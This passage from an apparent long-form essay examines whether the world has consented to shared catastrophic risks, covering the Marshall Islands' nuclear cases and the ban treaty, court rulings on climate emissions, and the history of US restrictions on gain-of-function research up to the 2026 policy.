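The states without nuclear weapons won their clearest success in paragraph F, where the Court held that Article VI requires the parties to achieve nuclear disarmament by negotiating in good faith, not just to take part in talks. American officials have since disputed this reading, and the text gives them some support, since Article VI contains a duty to pursue negotiations but no express duty to conclude them.

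The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the obligation. In April 2014 it filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that they had failed to negotiate disarmament. But the Court can decide a case only if the respondent state has consented to its jurisdiction. The United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had given general consent in advance; the other six had not, and none of those six agreed to appear. Since India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, the Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate had become customary law and bound them as well.

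In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It ruled that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its views. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had said at a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The Court considered this statement too general because it did not identify what the United Kingdom or the other two states had done wrong.

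The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the President's casting vote decided it. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted to dismiss, but so did judges from Italy and Japan, so the vote does not prove bias. A ruling this close on a preliminary point is still poor evidence about the merits. Judge James Crawford dissented, arguing that the Marshall Islands had joined a disagreement that many states had been having for years.

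In principle, the Marshall Islands could have sent a clear letter of complaint and started again. But in 2017 the United Kingdom changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states recognised by the NPT also consent and take part. A country exposed to the risk therefore cannot get a hearing unless the states that impose it agree.

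### The ban treaty

Other governments had meanwhile decided to create by treaty the prohibition that the Court had been unable to find in existing law. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on how nuclear explosions affect people, including those far from the target. The General Assembly then voted to begin negotiations, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) won the votes of 122 states on 7 July 2017 (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

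The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons prohibits developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Because it covers threats, a party cannot practise nuclear deterrence even if it never intends to fire. The treaty also has provisions on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described these as a unique feature, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

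On the day of the vote, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that they would never join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it "reflects or in any way contributes to the development of customary international law". The second refusal matters because customary law could bind them even if they never join the treaty. A state that wants to be exempt from a new custom has to object early and consistently.

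The parties to the TPNW have been just as consistent in their opposition. At their meeting in March 2025, they condemned nuclear deterrence as a policy that relies on the existence of a risk to everyone's survival. It is hard to argue that these states have tacitly consented to that risk.

AllAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the treaty banning nuclear weapons has 75 parties and 26 signatories. The campaign group ICAN counts both groups when it says on its website that most countries support the ban. Signatories have not yet accepted the treaty's obligations, so it binds only about two-fifths of the world's states. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

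Many states without nuclear weapons have also stayed out of the TPNW, and some of them want the protection of an ally's arsenal. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks in war, relies on the American "nuclear umbrella" and declined even to observe the treaty's 2026 conference, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、初の再検討会議開幕*. Japan's choice is a better example of consent to deterrence than any NPT signature, because its government could instead join the TPNW and give up the umbrella, but that consent covers only Japan.

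### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

The case that the nuclear states are keeping their side of the NPT bargain weakened in 2026. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February without a successor. The President of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The expiry does not by itself breach Article VI, which requires no particular agreement. Still, if the two largest nuclear powers have no limits in force and are modernising their weapons, it is difficult to see what they are doing to end the arms race "at an early date", as the article requires.

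The failure of the NPT review in May is more ambiguous evidence. These conferences work by consensus, so a single dispute can block the final text. According to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), this one deadlocked over Iran, and those of 2015 and 2022 each deadlocked over one regional issue. Three failures in a row therefore do not show broad opposition to the nuclear states. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, nevertheless finds continuing divisions over disarmament, as well as over non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

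The TPNW's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November, chaired by South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then destroyed them. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the argument that international tension justifies delaying disarmament, saying it made disarmament more urgent. The Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow accused the nuclear states of using deterrence to hold the world hostage. Participants also raised concerns about the growing role of deterrence and described the ban as a complement to the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The conference was due to close on 4 December with a document to guide the parties for the next five years, but nothing they agreed could bind the nuclear states.

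### What sustained objection proves

Some states accept nuclear deterrence, including allies that depend on it, but many others have objected through decades of resolutions, lawsuits and treaty-making, so their consent cannot be inferred from silence. Many of these states agreed in the NPT to tolerate five arsenals on a condition that, in their view, the owners have not met, and 75 have joined a treaty that bans deterrence outright.

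Other states' objections do not make deterrence illegal for the states that practise it. Those states have not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and a ban under customary law needs more agreement than the International Court of Justice found in 1996. If a customary ban did form, the United States, the United Kingdom and France could claim exemption as persistent objectors. They could not do so if the ban were a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state can opt out, such as the ban on genocide. Some states told the Court that the humanitarian rules of war are peremptory, but it thought the General Assembly's question did not require it to decide.

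Under international law, therefore, a nuclear state that objects to a ban can usually avoid being bound by it, while a state that objects to nuclear weapons remains exposed to them, along with its people. Defenders of deterrence who call it lawful rely mostly on the fact that the nuclear states have never consented to a rule against it.

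## Court rulings on greenhouse gas emissions

Nuclear states can say that they never agreed to a ban on their weapons. Governments whose countries burn fossil fuels are in a weaker position, because nearly all of them have joined climate treaties, and a much older rule forbids states from damaging one another's territory. But every country emits greenhouse gases, including those that complain about the damage, so emissions look like the best example of a risk that the whole world accepts. Since 2015, judges in several countries have had to decide whether people who take part in a practice can still object to the harm it does them.

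### How the question reached the International Court of Justice

Law students on a Pacific island began the campaign for an ICJ ruling in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The government of Vanuatu took up their idea. On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to request an advisory opinion, whereas it had been divided over its question about nuclear weapons. It asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are for states whose acts or omissions cause significant harm to it.

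States and international organisations, including the oil producers' group OPEC, sent 91 written statements and 62 further comments. The Mail & Guardian called the case the largest in the Court's history. All fourteen judges agreed on every part of the reply, delivered on 23 July 2025.

### Duties under treaties, custom and human rights law

In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice applied treaties, customary law and human rights law together. Some governments had argued that the climate treaties were a complete set of rules, so no state could rely on older, more general law. A special rule can displace a general one, but only if the two conflict or the states that made the special rule meant it to. The court found neither a conflict nor such an intention.

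Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party must submit a national climate plan and make it more demanding every five years. Governments write their own plans, but the Court held that each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme's projections indicate that the present plans are not. At least some governments are therefore probably falling short of their obligations, though the Court did not say which.

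The customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment goes back to an arbitration that ended in 1941, in which the United States won compensation for damage from the fumes of a Canadian smelter. The Court recognised a general duty of this kind in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and it now held that the duty covers the climate. Customary law also binds states outside the treaties, so the duty still applies to the United States after its departure from the Paris Agreement.

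The human rights at stake include the rights to life, health, an adequate standard of living, and privacy, family and home, according to the summary in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change, Advisory Opinion*. States must take the measures needed to protect people's enjoyment of these rights, which the Court said may include regulating private companies.

### What due diligence requires

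States must meet the customary duty with due diligence, which means taking all reasonable measures to prevent significant harm. The duty begins when there is a risk of such harm, even if none has occurred. The Court weighs the probability and severity of the possible harm together, and a state has to do more as they increase. This resembles Hansson's idea that exposing others to a risk needs a justification, but here states owe the duty to other states and can satisfy it without removing the risk.

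A state needs rules designed to cut greenhouse gas emissions deeply and rapidly, along with monitoring and enforcement. It must seek the scientific information needed to judge the danger, and must assess the effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead. Rich states with well-developed institutions have to do more than poor ones, but a lack of means does not fully exempt a state. A state also may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger.

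A state must sometimes also notify other states of its plans and consult them in good faith. The Court thought this particularly appropriate when a government changes its policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. Consultation does not require the consent of exposed states, so Vanuatu might be entitled to a hearing about a foreign coal mine but could not veto it.

A state that fails to take every measure within its power has acted unlawfully even if its failure causes no damage, rather like Thomson's player of Russian roulette who lands on an empty chamber. If the state does take every such measure, it is not responsible for harm that still occurs.

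### Emitting is not the wrongful act

The judges said that the wrongful act is the breach of a duty to protect the climate, "not the emission of GHGs per se". Two countries could therefore emit the same amount and only one of them be breaking the law, if the other was doing everything it could to reduce its emissions.

The Court said that a government's failure to take appropriate action may be wrongful, and that such a failure could include producing or consuming fossil fuels, licensing companies to explore for them, or subsidising them. This passage stood out because governments had mostly negotiated over emissions and kept decisions about fuel supply to themselves. But the Court did not rule on any particular licence or subsidy, and a government could still defend an oil licence by showing that it fitted within a plan that met the standard.

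Some participants objected that private companies produce most emissions, and that a state is not responsible for what companies do. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. If a power company burns coal without limit because parliament never set one, the wrongful act is parliament's omission. The opinion was not about the companies themselves. A similar argument might apply to a government that leaves AI companies unregulated.

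### Whose emissions caused the damage

Participants objected most forcefully that the causes are too mixed to attribute. Carbon dioxide from every country has been accumulating in the same air for two centuries, so nobody can say whose emissions caused the flooding of a particular house.

The Court answered that a breach does not require damage. A court could find that a state had regulated too little, and order it to do better, without tracing any of its emissions to a particular flood. The Court added that scientists can estimate each state's share of past and present global emissions. If several states have acted wrongfully, an injured state may bring a claim against only one of them.

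An injured state that seeks compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. It must first show that climate change contributed to the event that harmed it, such as a drought or a heatwave, which science can often help establish. It must then show how much of the damage is due to the state it is suing. The Court rejected both the view of some governments that causation was impossible to prove and the view of others that it should be presumed. The judges accepted that the link is more tenuous than with local pollution, and said that courts would have to examine it case by case.

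The second step is harder than multiplying the damage by a state's share of emissions, because the emissions were not wrongful in themselves. Suppose climate change causes $1 billion of damage to an island, and one country produced 5% of the emissions responsible. That country's share of the damage is $50 million, but if diligent regulation would have prevented only a fifth of its emissions, its breach accounts for about $10 million. The Court offered no formula for this calculation, although it said that judges may award a lump sum in exceptional cases when the exact damage is uncertain. Its answer rebuts the claim that attribution is impossible, but a claimant would still have to link the damage to the breach.

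The judges also held that states owe these duties to the whole international community. A state such as Zambia could therefore demand that another state stop breaching its duty to protect the climate, without proving any loss of its own. Only injured states could claim reparation for themselves.

### The General Assembly vote of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. According to United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change, Adopting Contentious, Yet Broadly Supported* (2026), the states voting against were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The Jerusalem Post listed India, Turkey, Qatar and Nigeria among those abstaining. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* reported that the United States had earlier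 tried to have the resolution withdrawn.

The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and asks all states to comply with the obligations the Court identified. The American representative objected to these "so-called obligations" and said that such a broad rule would interfere with each state's sovereign right to manage its energy policy. Saudi Arabia's representative insisted that states' climate obligations come only from the climate treaties. Neither argument relies on the rest of the world having consented to the two countries' emissions.

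The vote is good evidence of opinio juris because the resolution concerns existing law. In the nuclear case, states were too divided for the Court to find opinio juris. The United States could try to claim exemption as a persistent objector, but this would be awkward because it helped establish the rule in the smelter case. It would have to argue that the rule does not extend to the climate.

However, supporting the resolution committed governments to little. Vanuatu's representative assured members that it did not assign responsibility to any state. Climate Rights International, a campaign group, welcomed the text in *UN* (2026) but complained that the follow-up would not assess whether states were complying. Some of the 141 governments might have voted differently if they had expected it to cost them money.

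### Orders against governments

National courts have gone further by ordering particular governments to act. In the first major order, in 2015, a district court in The Hague ruled for the Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, and required the Dutch state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had been heading for a cut of about 17%. It argued on appeal that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's total, so cutting them would make almost no difference. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the order, basing it on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It reasoned that every country must do its part, because otherwise each could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others.

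In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. An association of older Swiss women had brought the case because heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had never calculated how much it could still emit. The judges did not order a specific cut in emissions and left Switzerland to choose its measures, under the supervision of other European governments.

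On the same day, the European court refused to hear the claims of six young people from Portugal against more than thirty European states. One reason was that the claimants were only within Portugal's jurisdiction, because a state's emissions do not bring everyone they affect within its jurisdiction. This leaves a serious gap for third parties. A Zambian farmer cannot use the convention against Switzerland as a Swiss pensioner can, even if Swiss emissions harm them both. The farmer depends on her government to bring a claim under customary law.

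On 28 January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled on a claim against the Dutch state by Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. The court found that the state had violated two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights: Article 8, which protects private and family life, and Article 14, which forbids discrimination. AFP's *Netherlands 'insufficiently' protects Caribbean island from climate change* (2026) quotes the court as finding that the state treated the islanders differently from people in the European Netherlands "without good reason". Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026) explains that the court faulted Dutch policy partly for lacking absolute targets for reducing emissions.

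The court ordered the state to put such targets into law, with interim targets up to 2050, and to carry out a plan by 2030 for adapting Bonaire to a warmer climate. Unlike the judges in Urgenda, the court did not set the figures itself, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights of* (2026). Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' law firm, calls the case the first climate case to apply the recent international rulings, in *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands to adopt*. As a lower-court judgment, it carries less authority than Urgenda.

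### Claims against companies

Claimants have had less success in obtaining orders against companies. In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, the Hague District Court ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from their 2019 level by the end of 2030. An appeals court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but could not find enough scientific agreement to set a percentage for one company. It also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, other suppliers would sell more to the same customers. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

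The clearest test of whether a distant victim can make a company pay came from Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide. He lives in Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which had never operated in Peru. Researchers had estimated that RWE was responsible for 0.47% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the start of the industrial age, so he asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood. He put this at about €17,000, which implies a total cost of

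€17,000 / 0.0047 ≈ €3.6 million.

He relied on a rule of German property law that lets an owner demand that a neighbour stop interfering with his property. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that the rule could apply to a large emitter on the other side of the world. An emitter that refused to help prevent the damage could have to pay in proportion to its share of emissions. The judges had indicated in 2017 that even someone who acts lawfully can be liable for interfering with another person's property, so RWE could not defend itself simply by showing that it had run its power stations legally.

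Lliuya lost because the threat to his own house was too small. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be shallow and slow if it did. A claimant in greater danger could still rely on the court's principle, although other German courts do not have to follow it.

His defeat also shows that property law gives limited protection against rare catastrophes. The median superforecaster put the risk of nuclear war at 0.05% a year, or about 1.5% over 30 years, which is not much higher than the probability the court found too low in his case. A judge who looked only at probability might dismiss that danger too. But the Hamm judges also considered how bad the flood would be, and the ICJ's test expressly combines probability with severity, so a small chance of mass death could still call for stringent precautions.

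In the United States, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, have spent eight years trying to get a similar claim to trial. They sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018, alleging that the companies knew for decades what their products would do and misled the public about it. They seek compensation for drought, wildfire and other damage. In May 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies to toss climate* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that a suit for damages does not become regulation just because it might influence an industry.

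The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026. They mainly argue that pollution crossing state borders is a matter for federal law. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that, on the companies' reading of earlier cases, a state that suffers pollution has limited power to apply its own law to emissions from elsewhere. Boulder answers that it is seeking compensation for deception and local injuries, not to control anyone's emissions. Several justices asked whether they could hear the appeal before a trial.

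Only eight justices are taking part, because Samuel Alito has recused himself. A four-four tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. KSUT does not expect a decision before spring 2027 (*SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder*, 2026). On 20 November, Andrée, Christensen and Paul still described the decision as forthcoming (*How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, 2026).

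Other American courts have mostly been less receptive than Colorado's. Hawaii's highest court let a similar claim by Honolulu proceed, but Maryland's dismissed three in 2026, saying that local governments were trying to use state law to regulate global conduct (National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* describes both). New York passed a law requiring large fossil fuel producers to pay a combined $75 billion for adapting the state to climate change. Two federal judges struck it down within a month of each other, as Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* reports. One held that charging producers for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which a state may not do without permission from Congress.

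### Three doubts about these rulings

The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, as American and Saudi officials stress, but the treaties and customary law it interprets are. If the Court read them correctly, a government that ignores the opinion may be breaking the law. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* calls the opinion a benchmark for states' conduct, and national judges can use it as one. The officials' objection is stronger on enforcement, because states that have not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction can refuse to take part in cases against them, as the Marshall Islands discovered in the nuclear cases.

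A second objection is that emissions continue despite the rulings. The emissions CSIRO projects for 2026, the year after the opinion, give little sign that courts are restraining governments. But widespread disobedience does not make conduct lawful, and some orders have had effects. To help meet the Urgenda target, the Dutch government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam five years early. The country then narrowly achieved the required 25% cut, with help from the pandemic. By contrast, after Switzerland lost its case, both chambers of its parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. Courts have changed policy in some places, but not enough to make much difference to the atmosphere.

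The most serious objection is that judges lack the democratic authority to decide how fast a country gives up fossil fuels. Voters can reasonably expect to make the trade-off between cheap heating now and a cooler climate later themselves. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyer told the US Supreme Court that if Boulder could sue, some 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy "by asking juries to impose catastrophic damages". A dissenting judge in Colorado had already warned of "regulatory chaos".

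Judges have tried to meet this objection by limiting what they order. The Dutch courts let the government choose how to reach the targets. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), the court in that case acknowledged that the politics were contested and chose a remedy that leaves room for dialogue. Boulder's lawyer says his clients want the companies to pay for part of the damage, not to sell less oil. This is only partly convincing, because a large enough bill would raise the price of fuel and reduce sales, as even some liberal justices suggested.

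Dutch voters can decide what risks the Netherlands takes with its own coast, but they cannot consent for people in Vanuatu or people not yet born. The democratic objection to court rulings on emissions is therefore weaker when a court protects people who had no vote than when it decides how citizens share costs among themselves.

### Taking part did not waive the right to object

The ICJ noted that every state emits greenhouse gases, but it did not treat this as acceptance of the risk and held that the duty to prevent harm still applies. It used differences in emissions and capabilities to decide how much each state has to do, not who may complain.

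There was also evidence that some states had expressly refused to give up their claims. When several states, including Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu, joined the climate treaties, they declared that the ordinary rules on responsibility for harm would continue to apply. Under international law, a state can waive a claim, or lose it through conduct that shows it has let the claim lapse. These declarations made it very hard to infer a waiver or a lapse from the states' signatures or from the fuel they went on burning.

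In 2018 the American judge William Alsup came close to treating the use of fossil fuels as a waiver of the right to object to their harms. He dismissed claims by San Francisco and Oakland against five oil companies, and asked whether it was fair to blame the suppliers when everyone had demanded the fuel and benefited from it. An appeals court later set his decision aside on jurisdictional grounds, without settling that question. His point has some force against a rich city full of cars, but little against Tuvalu, which has gained far less from fossil fuels and could lose most of its land. Most American rulings against such suits rest instead on the view that federal authorities should decide the matter, which has no bearing on whether the victims consented.

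Under the rulings, fossil emissions are not unlawful in themselves, and a state may continue them if it regulates them with due diligence. But it must also assess the danger, consult the states exposed and use the available means to reduce the harm. Anyone who cites emissions as a precedent for a new global risk has to accept these duties too.

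## How governments and scientists have restrained gain-of-function research

Courts began ruling on greenhouse gases only after warming had started to do damage. Gain-of-function research is a better test of whether people can stop a risk to everyone before a disaster happens, because nobody has proved that such research has started a pandemic. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), no scientific evidence for a laboratory leak has ever emerged. But the CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Even without proof, researchers or officials have halted some gain-of-function research three times since 2012.

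### Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might spread disease or resist antibiotics, though no accident had happened. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines, which it relaxed as years passed without the feared accidents.

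The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. The organisers of the meeting had also chosen who came, and people living near the laboratories had no part in it. In 1976, however, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions, which the council wrote into city law in 1977. This is a rare case in which representatives of the people most exposed to an experiment decided whether to allow it, although a dangerous organism could also have spread to people outside the city, whom the council did not represent.

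### The influenza researchers' moratorium

NIH had helped fund Fouchier's ferret experiments, as well as similar work by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that both omit from their papers the details that would let others repeat the experiments. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work. They thought their laboratories were safe, but accepted that they had to explain the benefits of the research and that governments needed time to discuss the issue.

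The pause lasted a year and covered laboratories in several countries. No law required it, so the researchers who had started it could also end it. In February 2012 the World Health Organization consulted 22 people, mostly specialists in influenza or public health, who favoured publishing the papers in full. The American advisory board then dropped its objection to this, and both papers appeared. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, except in countries such as the United States that had not yet settled their rules.

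Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funded much of this research, argued in a 2012 article that its benefits outweighed its risks, and that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature. As Hansson's pesticide example shows, a larger natural risk does not by itself justify adding a laboratory one. Fauci's case therefore depended on his claim that the experiments would help scientists stay ahead of natural pandemics. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, replies that the next pandemic virus was a coronavirus, not H5N1, but one pandemic is weak evidence about what the research could predict. His stronger objection is that the government commissioned Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment only after the experiments had caused an outcry.

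### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause followed three safety lapses at federal laboratories, none of which made anyone ill. That summer, dozens of CDC staff in Atlanta learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax. The CDC had also shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on NIH's campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox.

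Officials meant the pause to stop the most dangerous experiments. It halted 21 projects, but NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people diagnosed with it. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop mice that the virus would make ill, so that they could test treatments.

US officials consulted more widely during the funding pause than at any other step. The National Academies held two public meetings, an ethicist wrote a study of the moral questions, and the advisory board made recommendations. Gryphon's risk assessment did not settle how likely a pandemic was, so officials had to decide while published estimates still differed by a factor of millions. NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 and added an extra layer of review for the riskiest grants, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research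 can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

### A committee that saw few projects

A committee at the Department of Health and Human Services carried out the new reviews. It had to find that a project was ethically justifiable, that its potential benefits justified its risks, and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. These criteria included two of the conditions that most moral theories support for imposing a risk, but none gave the people exposed a say in the decision.

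A project reached the committee only if its funding agency thought it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects reached it in the first five years. NIH never referred the coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan, because its staff noted that nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved infect people. The first projects the committee approved included new experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of the approval from a report in *Science* in 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested that the government had kept the reviewers' names and reasons secret. In 2023 Congress's auditors found that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

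Biosafety advocates therefore have good evidence that the earlier reviews were weak. Perhaps few projects reached the committee because few were dangerous, but outsiders could not check this because they could not see which projects the agencies had decided not to send.

### The 2024 policy and the executive order

In May 2024, after asking for public comments, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a broader policy. According to OSTP's text, it replaced the 2017 framework and two older policies on "dual use" research, which is useful work that somebody could also misuse. In January 2025, NIH told applicants that researchers themselves were responsible for judging whether their projects fell within the policy's scope. West and Bohn (2025) explain in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* that the policy also barred federal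 funding for covered research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH then rescinded its instructions on the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order described the possible harm in general terms, such as widespread deaths and economic damage, and gave no estimate of its probability.

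In June, NIH gave researchers 13 days to report any affected projects, the Washington Examiner reported in *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. NIH would terminate dangerous projects run by foreign bodies in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other dangerous projects at least until the replacement policy took effect, according to the notice as quoted by the University of Maine. The replacement policy took more than 14 months instead of the planned four.

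### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Several earlier rules relied on lists of named pathogens, but this one can apply to research on any microbe or toxin. A substantial risk of one of the seven prohibited outcomes can be enough for it to apply. The government will also refuse to fund any life sciences research involving countries, foreign institutions or people that it lists as "of concern".

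Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive federal money. The researcher and an institutional committee must first assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid a prohibited result. The plan must prevent the dangerous research from happening, so a proposal to do it safely does not qualify. A new national review board then advises the funding agency on whether the project is outside the prohibited category. The board should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 if there is a public health emergency or the work is critical to national security.

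A board's decision then depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a mere potential, but the U.S. Government gives no probability for either. It says only that research has "potential" if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". It adds in a footnote that the possible benefits for vaccines and other medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. Two conscientious boards could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment, even though Bhattacharya describes the ban as explicit.

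A researcher whose work unexpectedly seems to enter the prohibited category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. They may also face claims under the False Claims Act, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. That law allows the government to recover triple damages from people who obtain its money dishonestly. Each year, the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers describe their projects as harmless, to catch any that are wrong.

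### Mirror organisms and computer models

The policy also prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards this goal, warned in *Science* that such mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators. They recommended against trying to make one, which they thought would not be possible for at least a decade.

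In this case, officials acted on theoretical reasoning alone, long before an accident was possible. But the case was unusually easy, because no laboratory had to close a successful programme and some of the scientists best placed to do the work wanted it stopped. It provides little evidence about whether governments would act as early against a technology that already has customers.

The government restricts computer modelling less than laboratory work. Researchers may use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once they propose to make the agent in a laboratory. In 2025 the administration had warned that artificial intelligence could help malicious people synthesise pathogens. It nevertheless chose to monitor computer-based research instead of refusing to fund it, according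 to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Treating computer work more leniently makes sense for accidents, because a computer file cannot infect anybody, but it gives less protection against misuse, since someone could steal the design and build the agent.

### The missing guidance

The policy gave federal agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell institutions how to comply, although another passage allows them 180 days to issue guidance. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed NIH's guidance as awaited. Projects that NIH has flagged must remain paused until the guidance and the review procedures are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

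Some of these projects had therefore been on hold for well over a year, and the national board had not yet considered whether they were dangerous. Delay may suit people who think the work should never restart, but it holds up harmless projects for as long as dangerous ones, and nobody has had to justify a halt of that length.

### The price of a vague ban

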